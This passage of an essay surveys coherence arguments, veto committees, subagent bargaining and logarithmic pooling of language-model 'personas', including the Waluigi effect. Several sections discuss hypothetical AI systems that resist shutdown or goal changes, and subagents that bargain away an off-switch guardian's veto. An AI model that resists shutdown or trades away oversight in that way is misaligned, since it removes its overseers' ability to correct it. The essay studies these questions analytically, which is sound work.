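Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, presents a version of the argument and credits earlier work by Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out its steps before rejecting it:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
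2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility.

People who accept the argument usually add that such an agent would probably seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. A mind whose parts disagree might behave less single-mindedly, but according to the argument, it would then be wasting something, and a sufficiently advanced system would have stopped doing that.

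Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) supports the first step with a trader who wants both apples and oranges.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 1 |
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

The trader has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed price explains these trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two. If one part of the trader wanted apples and another wanted oranges, neither would have reason to prefer this result to making no trades.

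Yudkowsky describes such examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as theorems. They also concern agents that trade, and an agent that turns down most trades can avoid this kind of loss without having a price for anything.

### A committee that refuses trades

John Wentworth built on this possibility in a 2019 essay, "Why Subagents?". He models an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any change to the status quo. Suppose the committee has two members and three options.

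| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |

If someone offers X first, the committee accepts it and then refuses to swap it for Y, because the first member would drop from 2 to 1. If Y comes first, the committee accepts Y and refuses to swap it for X. Its preferences are path-dependent, since what it ends up with depends on the order of the offers.

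The committee's preferences are also incomplete. A committee holding Y would refuse both X and a slightly better version of X, worth 2.1 and 1.1, so X and Y are not tied. A utility function that treated every refusal as a tie would have to give Y the same score as both versions of X, although the committee prefers the better version.

Still, no series of accepted trades can return this committee to where it started. Each trade leaves at least one member better off and none worse off, so the sum of its members' utilities always rises. The foraging animal could end up back where it started because its drives voted by majority.

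The committee ranks options by the Pareto rule, and Wentworth adds the rule that it keeps what it has when the options are unranked. The committee therefore can't trade a tree for a bush and then the bush for a poorer tree, because it would refuse the first trade.

Wentworth's main example was financial markets. A market's later behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders, who never agree to give wealth to one another for nothing. Two markets with the same prices may therefore behave differently later. If so, a market could be hard to exploit without having a utility function of its own.

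Wentworth also argued the converse, that any incomplete preferences over a finite number of options match those of some veto committee, provided they contain no cycles. Similarly, if an agent's preferences over gambles on a finite set of outcomes satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except completeness, they match those of a committee of utility functions, though the committee may need infinitely many members.

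### Whether the vetoes or the subagents matter

Readers objected that these results come from the unanimity requirement rather than from the subagents. The same two members would act as a single maximizer if they added up their utilities, and three members voting by majority could have cyclic preferences as a group. Wentworth agreed that most of the result comes from how the members interact.

An agent can also make the same choices as a committee without containing subagents. For example, a simple device could accept a new place only if it offered more food and no less cover than the present one. Its choices would exactly match those of a committee in which hunger and safety each had a veto, but nothing in the device would want food or cover. An agent may also leave options unranked because it lacks information or time to think.

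Wentworth expects real subagents for an evolutionary reason. Changing one committee member's goals still leaves a committee without circular preferences, so evolution could safely try many combinations of goals. Random changes to other designs would be more likely to produce circular preferences. This is a conjecture, and it assumes the veto rule, which is the part that most needs explaining. In Minsky's theory, for example, Eat can take control from Play without Play's consent.

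Vetoes may describe some human choices well. Yudkowsky recounts an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator who could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry at the administrator for even considering the question. Wentworth thought the veto model fits people facing trade-offs between sacred values like these.

But refusing to compare can waste both money and lives. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the administrator could also spend $10,000 on training nurses, which would save an expected 100 lives, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine, which would save three. An administrator who bought only the liver would spend $1,000,000 to save one life, when the other two options together would have saved 103 for $110,000. Similarly, a veto committee never accepts a loss, but it can miss gains that all its members would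 welcome.

### The contract reply

These missed gains led Wentworth to withdraw the original claim. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the members of a veto committee would agree in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose the committee is about to receive a single offer, which is equally likely to be worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, or the reverse. If each member has a veto, the committee refuses either offer and both members get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. Under this agreement, the committee acts on these offers like an agent that adds up its members' utilities.

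Wentworth and Lorell's own example is about choosing a pizza together.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they hold a mushroom pizza and can get only anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they hold anchovy and can get pepperoni, David vetoes it. Under the contract, John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second. The pair then ranks all five toppings, from best to worst, as sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

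The contract may need some randomness to appeal to both David and John. Suppose they get 20 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they made every swap, David would gain 40 points from the first kind and lose 60 from the second. So they can agree that David gives up the veto with probability one in three. On average, they then make 20 swaps of each kind. They have anchovy as often as before, 20 mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and David and John each gain 20 points.

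Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any committee that prefers B to A but does not rank C against either. With a contract to randomize its choices, the committee can get B more often and A less often without changing how often it gets C. Only a committee whose preferences have no such gaps has nothing to gain this way, and a utility function can represent those preferences. The members do not need a common scale for their preferences, since each only has to compare the outcomes with and without the contract, but they still have to bargain over which contract to sign.

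The argument makes several assumptions about the members:

- **They can keep promises.** Once the offer worth 3 and −1 arrives, the second member would prefer to veto it. Something has to prevent this, as the ropes did for Ulysses.
- **They look ahead when they sign.** In the pizza example, John and David accept or refuse each trade without thinking about later ones, yet they sign the contract entirely for its later benefits. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is inconsistent. They suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could do the looking ahead instead.
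- **They have similar beliefs.** A member who thought the unfavourable offer had a 90 percent chance would expect to lose 0.6 by signing.

Private information is another obstacle. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation may miss trades that would benefit both. In Alonso and colleagues' model, brain systems also have private information about their needs, so sharing a body may not remove this problem.

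Some choices also happen only once. Suppose two castaways expect a boat with room for one. Agreeing to draw lots may give each a better chance of survival than fighting would, but the loser has every reason to break the agreement and nothing to gain later from keeping it. Rival drives in one body usually meet again, so keeping an agreement can benefit them later.

### Whether an agent can keep incomplete preferences

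Thornley disputes both the coherence argument and the contract reply. The theorems people cite for the coherence argument don't establish its first step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but completeness is one of those axioms, and the theorem doesn't address waste. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

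*Money-Pump Arguments* offers an argument for completeness based on a series of swaps, such as trading a tree for a bush and then the bush for a poorer tree. Thornley replies that an agent can refuse anything worse than what it has already turned down without having to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C. This policy would conflict with its preferences only if B were worse than A and C were worse than B. Both B and C would then be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw the choice would never have given up A.

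One critic answered that an agent following this policy gradually completes its preferences, because each refusal limits what it may choose later. But these limits need not determine every choice. An agent that has traded X for Y may still trade back, since it has turned down nothing it prefers to X.

Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that their committee misses the pepperoni because it considers only the current offer. An agent that knew it could exchange anchovy for pepperoni later would take both trades. It ranks anchovy neither above nor below the other two toppings, so neither trade goes against its preferences. An agent that couldn't see ahead would miss the pepperoni but would never find out, so it would have no reason to change. The contract argument therefore applies mainly when someone with foresight designs an agent that lacks it. Thornley accepts that training might work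 this way.

This is a good defence of a single mind that has no view about anchovy, but it is weaker for a mind with real subagents. John thinks anchovy is worse than mushroom and would accept it only as a step towards pepperoni. Once the anchovy arrives, David would rather keep it. Foresight alone doesn't get them to the pepperoni, so they still need an enforceable agreement.

Thornley is interested in the question because an AI system with no preference between an early shutdown and a later one might have little reason to interfere with its off switch, even if it had clear preferences about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that any plan to build such a system has to get around their argument.

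*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues, like Thornley, that incompleteness is valuable, and applies the point to human preferences. Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers and do not let people say that two answers are incomparable. Forced choices can make a rational person look erratic. Someone with two conflicting values might choose X and Y equally often, even after X improves slightly. A model with a single utility function would treat this pattern as error. The paper recommends modeling such a person with several utility functions instead.

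### Members with different beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell noted that members with different beliefs could make bets, which might rescue the contract. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) had already worked out what an efficient agreement between parties with different beliefs looks like. The paper's examples are two countries sharing an AI system and a couple sharing a household robot, but the mathematics applies equally to subagents.

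In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob | 27 | 27 |

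Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet. A robot that maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities would never follow it. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to one person scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot would always split. If Alice's weight were above two-thirds, the robot would give her the whole cake whatever its colour.

Critch proved that an efficient policy has to evaluate each action by each member's own beliefs, and has to change the members' weights over time:

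weight of member j ∝ wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations)

Here wⱼ is member j's starting weight, and Pⱼ is the probability that the member gave to what the agent has since observed, given the agent's actions. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees a red cake, their weights become 90 and 10 percent. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem are the special case in which all members have the same beliefs.

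If one member assigns twice as much probability as the other to what happens, ten times in a row, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 1,024. It also gains influence over unrelated decisions. If hunger expects few predators and safety expects many, a quiet month would give hunger more say about where to sleep as well as where to eat. Being right about predators doesn't make hunger's goals more important, but both drives would have accepted these terms at the start because each expected to gain influence.

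Critch suggests that this might explain why people often feel that observing the world can answer a moral question. If a person is a mixture of outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, then evidence for one outlook's beliefs would also give its values more influence, and the person might experience that change as discovering what is right.

The result assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and still disagree, a strange assumption for drives that share the same senses. If the safety drive has noticed tracks that the hunger drive missed, both may do better by sharing the information than by betting, and Critch proposes that members might trade information for weight. The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A policy that ignores Bob completely can be efficient if every policy that is better for Bob is worse for Alice.

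### Bargaining instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant rejects adding subagents' utilities for a different reason. In *Respecting your local preferences*, he imagines a person who is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third in favour of playing video games. Saving the world matters so much more than video games that any ordinary sum of the two parts' utilities would have the person work all the time. Garrabrant instead has the parts bargain using a weighted version of Nash's formula, which multiplies their gains.

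Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of world, and an hour of work does one unit of good in the first, two in the second, and so on up to five. The person has to choose in advance what to do in each. Because the world-saving part has twice the weight, its total is squared before multiplying.

| Worlds in which the person works | Good done | Worlds left for games | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
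| All five | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 14 | 1 | 196 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2 | 288 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 | 243 |

The best plan is to work in the three kinds of world where work does the most good and play games in the other two. Since Nash's formula needs no common scale, the enormous value of saving the world doesn't change this plan.

Garrabrant calls this approach geometric rationality. Its main drawback, as he acknowledges in *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational*, is that it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which is different from Arrow's independence condition. Under this axiom, mixing two gambles with the same chance of a third doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers. An agent that satisfies the theory's axioms never strictly prefers a gamble to each of its possible outcomes.

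Subagents that bargain by maximizing the product of their expected utilities may prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. If two parts of an agent each want a different thing, worth 1 to that part and 0 to the other, the product is 0 for either thing and ½ × ½ = ¼ for a coin toss between them. But if the agent calculated again after the toss, the product would be 0 for accepting the result and ¼ for tossing again, so it might never stop. The parts therefore have to agree on a policy and stick to it. *Unpacking geometric rationality* (December 2025) explains that a policy here can simply be a probability for each action, and that multiplying utilities directly assumes both parts would get 0 without an agreement.

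A critic of Garrabrant's view proposed keeping the axiom and describing outcomes in more detail. Winning something in a fair toss could then count as a different outcome from getting it by decree, and a single utility function could value the first more highly. This works, but it makes the coherence argument less useful for predicting what an AI system will do, because having a utility function rules out much less behavior if that function can depend on how an outcome came about.

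The axiom was still under discussion in 2026. "On the Independence Axiom", an essay published that March, became one of the most upvoted posts on the forum LessWrong that cite *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

### Coalitional agency

In 2025 Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more ambitious theory called coalitional agency. It describes agents as coalitions of cooperating and competing subagents, which are themselves coalitions. Ngo credits Minsky with the basic idea and wants a mathematical theory that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries.

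Ngo argues against adding utilities because an agent that does so has no lasting commitment to respecting each party. In another cake example, Alice and Bob both value cake in proportion to its size. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. With equal weights, it is indifferent to how the cake is split, so the slightest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them.

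One reply was that Alice and Bob might be happy with an agent that gave each cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, since both could then expect more cake overall. Ngo answered that each would have a reason to exaggerate the cost of supplying them, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would have a reason to leave. A weighted sum may be the right result of ideal bargaining, but subagents that can lie and break promises need a more robust way to combine their preferences.

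Ngo therefore suggests that subagents should bargain over procedures, and choose ones in which each does best by playing along. When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose. A larger agent would need different procedures for different tasks:

- **Predictions** would come from a betting market among the subagents, since events eventually show who was right.
- **Actions** would come from an auction. The subagent that wins control pays its bid and receives the reward that its plan earns, so it loses by bidding more than it expects to earn.
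- **Values** would come from a vote, because no later event can show which values were correct. Ngo favours drawing one ballot at random, with each subagent's chance equal to its share of the votes.

The auction fixes a weakness in Humphrys's robots, whose modules paid nothing for winning and could not safely choose their own bids. The random ballot is less convincing, because it can miss a compromise that two subagents prefer. Ngo expects them to negotiate and switch their votes to the compromise, which brings back the problem of keeping promises. Negotiation also gives each subagent a reason to start from an extreme position.

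Ngo conjectures that ideal bargainers would often settle on a system like this one, and cites Critch's shifting weights as partial support because they work much like bets in a market. Ngo also calls the theory vague and tentative. A later paper Ngo co-wrote on pooling subagents' probability distributions formalizes part of the idea.

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that alignment research lacks a good formal account of agents made of other agents, and that such an account should treat the whole as an agent, like its parts. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

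In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) start from actions instead of preferences. They describe an agent by a table with a row for each possible act, a column for each state of its environment, and an outcome in each cell. They then define when one agent is a subagent of another. In their framework, unlike Arrow's, a group can have options that none of its members has. A person who has made a commitment, such as Ulysses tied to the mast, also counts as a subagent of their earlier self because they now have fewer options.

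Richard Ngo's page for research students lists a project that treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly shared interests. Ainslie based his account of self-control on the same idea.

### When one part works against the rest

Ngo argues that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same agent. A goal that can learn from experience therefore tends to develop ways of avoiding or winning conflicts with its rivals. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how many misaligned subagents an agent can have and still act successfully, and which subagents are most important to keep aligned.

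A veto committee is especially vulnerable to a member that plans ahead. In the original example, X was worth 2 to the first member and 1 to the second, and Y was worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the first member expects an offer of X later, it can veto Y and wait, gaining an extra point if X arrives. But the second member can veto X for the same reason, and both stay at 0 although either option would have been better for both. Wentworth's committee avoids such deadlocks only because its members don't consider later offers.

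Other rules have different weaknesses. A member of a committee that adds up utilities can gain by exaggerating its preferences. Under Critch's shifting weights, a member that could tamper with the agent's observations could take control by making its own predictions come true. Critch and Russell do not cover this case, because they assume the members choose a policy and then leave the agent to carry it out. They recommend studying members that keep some control afterwards, as real subagents presumably would.

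A reader of Wentworth's 2019 essay suggested having one subagent veto any plan that would stop people from switching the system off. Wentworth replied that this subagent would itself be a utility maximizer, so someone would still have to write a utility function that reliably protects the off switch.

The contract argument raises a further problem for this design. If the guardian wants the switch to work in as many situations as possible, the other subagents could offer to protect the switch in many situations where it would otherwise fail, in return for the guardian's consent to disable it in a few. The guardian would gain by accepting, but those few might be the situations in which people most need the switch.

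## A theory of subagents inside neural networks, 2025 to 2026

Ngo wanted a theory in which a group of subagents is itself an agent and can be a subagent of a larger one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops one version, intended mainly for systems such as language models. It describes every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A group combines its members' distributions into a single distribution, so the group can then join a larger group as a member.

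### Agents as probability distributions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its predictions also determine how it acts. Lee and colleagues connect this with active inference, a theory in which an agent expects the outcomes it seeks and acts to bring them about. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself pet one.

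In the model, agent i gives each outcome o a probability Pᵢ(o), and its welfare when o happens is the natural logarithm log Pᵢ(o). Welfare is about −0.11 for an outcome given a probability of 0.9 and −4.61 for one given 0.01, so an agent does best when the outcome it gives the highest probability happens. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of the training text.

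Each member of a group has a weight βᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. There are two standard ways to combine the members' distributions:

- **Linear pooling** takes a weighted average: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o). The result is the same as picking a member at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting it act.
- **Logarithmic pooling** multiplies the probabilities, each raised to its weight: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z. The number Z rescales the results to sum to 1. If any member with a positive weight gives an outcome a probability of zero, so does the pool.

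Lee and colleagues focus on logarithmic pooling, which adds up the members' welfare functions with weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and turns the total back into probabilities. Many neural networks do something similar in their last step, when they exponentiate a score for each option and rescale the results. If several parts of a network each add something to the scores, its output is a logarithmic pool of distributions that correspond to those parts. The mathematics therefore applies widely, but it doesn't show that the parts have goals.

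### When every member gains

The welfare gap measures what a member gains or loses by joining a group:

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Both sums run over all outcomes. The first is the member's average welfare when the group acts, and the second is its average welfare when it acts alone. The next table shows an example with two equally weighted members and three possible outcomes.

| Distribution | X | Y | Z | Welfare gap for each member |
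|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | |
| Second member | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | about +0.04 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | about −0.09 |

Before rescaling, logarithmic pooling gives X a value of 0.9 and gives Y and Z √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 each. These add up to 0.96, and dividing by 0.96 raises X to 0.9375.

The group gives Y, the first member's second choice, 0.05875 less probability than that member would acting alone. The member gains about 0.086 from the 0.0375 that moves to X, its favourite, and loses about 0.047 from the 0.02125 that moves to Z, its last choice. Its net gain is about 0.04, and the second member gains the same amount, with Y and Z reversed. Both can gain because they share a favourite and disagree only about what comes second. Linear pooling leaves X's probability unchanged and moves 0.04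 from each member's second choice to its last.

Lee and colleagues also write the gap in another form:

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the member's distribution. KL is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool is less uncertain than the member. In the example, the gap is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041 = 0.040.

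### Groups in which someone must lose

This means that linear pooling cannot benefit every member. An average of different distributions is always more uncertain than those distributions are on average, so at least one member must be less uncertain than the pool, and that member loses.

The result matters less for specialists with a shared goal. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses linear pooling to combine the answers of several language models, because a majority vote would treat a model that is 60 percent sure of an answer the same as one that is 99 percent sure. The aim is a correct answer, so it doesn't matter whether each model would have preferred its own distribution.

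With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit everyone either. The pool's probability for an outcome always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' probabilities. If two members with equal weights give the same outcome 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives it about 0.79. The less certain member gains about 0.08 and the more certain one loses about 0.25. If they favour opposite outcomes, both lose. Majority voting between two options can't produce a circle, but avoiding circles doesn't ensure that every member is better off.

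With three or more outcomes, every member of a group of any size can gain from pooling. Lee and colleagues prove this with members that are all nearly certain of one shared outcome. Each member also gives a small probability to a private outcome and a far smaller one to every other member's private outcome. Pooling almost eliminates the private outcomes, which brings the shared one even closer to certain. This construction needs one more outcome than there are members. Three outcomes are still enough for any number of members, because a copy of a member gains exactly as much as the original, and slightly altered copies still gain.

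Some members, however, can't be reconciled. Suppose each of three members gives 0.98 to a different outcome and 0.01 to each of the other two. With equal weights, the pool gives every outcome one-third, and each member loses about 2.96. Other weights don't help. Even if one member has nearly all the weight, the others still reduce the probability of its favourite outcome to slightly below 0.98, so it loses too.

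The foraging animal's drives have a milder form of the same difficulty. Suppose hunger, safety and curiosity keep their original rankings, and each gives 0.6 to its first choice, 0.3 to its second and 0.1 to its last. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives the tree, the bush and the thicket one-third each, so the circle becomes a three-way tie. But each drive loses about 0.44 compared with acting alone.

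### Splitting a subagent into smaller ones

A theory of agents within agents has to allow subagents to have subagents of their own. Logarithmic pooling handles part of this well, because replacing a subagent with smaller ones that pool to the same distribution and split its weight doesn't change the group's behaviour.

The benefits of joining don't necessarily extend to a member's own subagents. Suppose the first member from the earlier example consists of two equally weighted subagents that differ in how strongly they avoid Z.

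| Subagent | X | Y | Z | Welfare gap in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly avoids Z | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.001 | about −0.07 |
| Tolerates Z | 0.826 | 0.083 | 0.092 | about +0.25 |

The two pool to (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), so the larger group behaves as before, and the first member as a whole still gains 0.04. But the larger group gives Z a probability of about 0.03, which is much too high for the subagent that strongly avoids it. Lee and colleagues prove that a split like this is possible in any group whose members all gain. Similarly, a person could benefit overall from joining a team but get less of the sleep they want.

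Whether everyone gains therefore depends on how one divides the network into subagents, and the theory leaves this choice almost entirely open. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zero probabilities is a logarithmic pool of as many different subagents as one likes. One can even choose some of the subagents in advance and find others that complete the pool. So one can't tell from a network's output at a single step which subagents it contains, or whether it contains any.

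Requiring every subagent to gain limits the ways an agent can be divided. It rules out dividing an agent with a uniform distribution, because no member can benefit from joining a group that treats all outcomes as equally likely. It also generally rules out splitting an agent into near-copies of itself, since their small gains and losses cancel out to a first approximation. But when one division meets the requirement, similar ones usually do too, because small changes to the members leave their gains positive, so the output alone is not enough to choose among them.

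### Good and bad personas

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, the idea that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour, for example through role-play. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. They treat Luigi and Waluigi as two of several personas whose distributions pool to form the model's distribution.

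They first ask what happens when Luigi's weight rises but the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same. Developers often impose a limit of this kind during training to protect what a model has already learned. For small changes in the weights, Δβᵢ, the log-probability of each outcome changes by approximately

Δβ₁v₁(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

where vᵢ(o) is log Pᵢ(o) minus its average over the whole model's outcomes. If Luigi's weight goes up, changes in the other weights have to cancel most of the effect.

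Suppose the personas differ only in helpfulness, with Luigi at 2, a milder persona at 1 and Waluigi at −1. Raising Luigi's weight by 0.10 leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if the milder persona's weight falls by 0.15 and Waluigi's rises by 0.05. Here, Waluigi does gain from the attempt to strengthen Luigi.

But personas other than Waluigi can also provide the balance. If there is an extremely helpful persona at 3, Luigi can gain 0.05 of weight from it and 0.05 from the milder one. The model's behaviour again stays the same, and Waluigi's weight doesn't change. The inequality that Lee and colleagues prove allows for this, because it counts reductions in helpful personas as well as increases in opposed ones.

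They also conclude that if Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no helpful persona loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise for behaviour to stay close to what it was. This case cannot occur. The weights always sum to 1, so if Luigi gains weight and no other helpful persona loses any, Waluigi must lose weight. The theorem therefore gives a way the effect could happen, but it doesn't show that strengthening a good persona must strengthen a bad one.

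The theorem also covers only one step of text at a time. If the change in weights barely changes the model's output, users won't notice a stronger Waluigi at that step. The stronger Waluigi could matter only in another context, such as a role-play prompt, and the theorem doesn't cover how weights carry over between contexts.

### Bringing out a bad persona in order to suppress it

As a second result on personas, Lee and colleagues argue that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce bad behaviour more than strengthening Luigi alone. They call this method "Waluigi shattering".

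Suppose a model's existing personas differ only in whether their answers are polite or curt, and all of them give dangerous answers equally often. Small changes in the personas' weights can't make dangerous answers less common. Adding a persona that gives dangerous answers more often makes a reduction possible, because training can then push the model away from that persona.

The benefit depends on how well the available personas separate dangerous answers from the rest. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers 10 percent of the time, and training may change its distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.02. The best small change would cut the rate by about 6 percentage points if the personas separated those answers perfectly, and by about 3 if they separated them half as well.

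The proof works only if Waluigi adds something that no combination of the existing personas provides and that is related to the bad outcomes. The appendix includes this condition, but the main statement of the theorem leaves it out. If the condition fails, bringing out Waluigi adds no control.

The proof doesn't require the new persona to be bad. A persona that gave dangerous answers unusually rarely could provide the same control, and training would then push the model towards it. The theorem compares having an extra means of control with not having it, not bad personas with good ones. It also leaves out the drawbacks of bringing Waluigi out, although training a model to produce dangerous answers could use up much of the permitted change or do lasting harm. The result is a reason to test the method but doesn't show that it is better in practice.

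Lee and colleagues support their theory with proofs and do not test it on trained networks. They present the persona results as a theoretical baseline and use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for components of their probability model. These components need not match anything identifiable inside a real network.

### Predicting something and wanting it

The most questionable step is treating what an agent predicts as what it wants. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 percent chance may hope for sunshine. The step is more reasonable for a language model, since its probabilities determine what it writes. But a model can give a high probability to a villain's next line in a story without having the villain's goals.

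A single distribution also can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. If its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, even though its goal is harmless. A drone whose goal was to cause an accident might do the same. To make the drone safe, someone would need to know whether to correct its map or its goal.

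The impossibility result for two outcomes depends on treating prediction and desire as the same. Lee and colleagues start from a more general model, in which an agent's welfare need not match its probabilities. Suppose one member gives X a probability of 0.9 but wants Y, while another gives Y a probability of 0.9 but wants X. If they are weighted equally, the pooled probability of each outcome is 0.5. Each member's chance of getting what it wants rises from 10 to 50 percent, so both gain.

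The appeal to training is also weaker than it looks, because training and the welfare gap both use a log-probability but reward different things. Training keeps the text fixed and adjusts the model's probabilities, ideally until they match the text. With the welfare gap, a member's probabilities stay fixed while what happens changes, and the best possible result is for the member's favourite outcome to happen every time.

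The apparent gains from joining a group may come only from greater certainty, not from cooperation. In the first example, a member that acted alone and always chose X would gain about 0.25, roughly six times what it gains from the logarithmic pool. No group could offer it more. Members therefore benefit from joining only if they can't choose their favourite on their own. Language models can do this fairly easily, because developers can lower a setting called temperature to make a model choose its most probable tokens more often.

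### How the model avoids Arrow's theorem

Logarithmic pooling always produces a consistent ranking, because it gives each outcome a number. Its ranking of two outcomes depends only on how strongly each member favours one over the other, so other outcomes don't affect it. It follows unanimous preferences, and when at least two members have positive weight, none is a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the members supply the strength of their preferences as well as their rankings.

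The model therefore needs the members' numbers to be comparable. Having every distribution sum to 1 isn't enough, because that doesn't fix how much influence each member should have. For example, squaring hunger's probabilities for the tree, the bush and the thicket and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves hunger's ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on the pool as doubling its weight without reducing the other members' weights. The foraging animal's three-way tie becomes 43 percent for the tree, 34 for the bush and 23 for the thicket, which is hunger's order.

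Hunger prevails here because it is more decisive, which doesn't mean that food matters more to the animal. Different weights could correct for this, but the model takes the weights as given. It also takes the subagents' distributions as given, so it doesn't address what would happen if a subagent learned to exaggerate its certainty. If a network's parts were all trained together, training might set suitable weights, as natural selection might for an animal's drives.

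### Other accounts of agents made of agents

Pooling also leaves out how subagents affect one another. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), which draws on the same tradition, describes agents that influence each other through what they sense and do. Under suitable conditions, a group of them can be described as one larger agent. Some of the members' senses and actions connect them to one another, and others connect the group to the outside world. This arrangement is closer than pooling to how Minsky's agencies work.

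A whole can also have a goal that none of its parts has. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common kind of learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict rewards accurately, and the actor chooses actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they act as if they were maximizing it. A weighted compromise between their separate goals would not describe this shared goal.

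Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as an agent if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. They point out that anything would pass this test if any goal could be attributed to it, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. They therefore also require the supposed agent to change its behaviour in at least some circumstances. The pooling model needs a similar restriction, since almost any distribution can be divided into subagents. One possible test is whether a division found in one set of situations predicts the network's behaviour in new ones better than treating the network as a single agent does.

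## Whether language models contain competing agents

Pooling theory can divide almost any output into subagents, so researchers need other evidence to tell whether a language model contains them. The model's choices are the easiest evidence to collect, but a theorem from economics implies that circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, are weak evidence by themselves. Rival subagents are still a natural explanation for such a cycle, just as May explained students' circular choices by treating attributes as voters.

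### How many selves a set of choices requires

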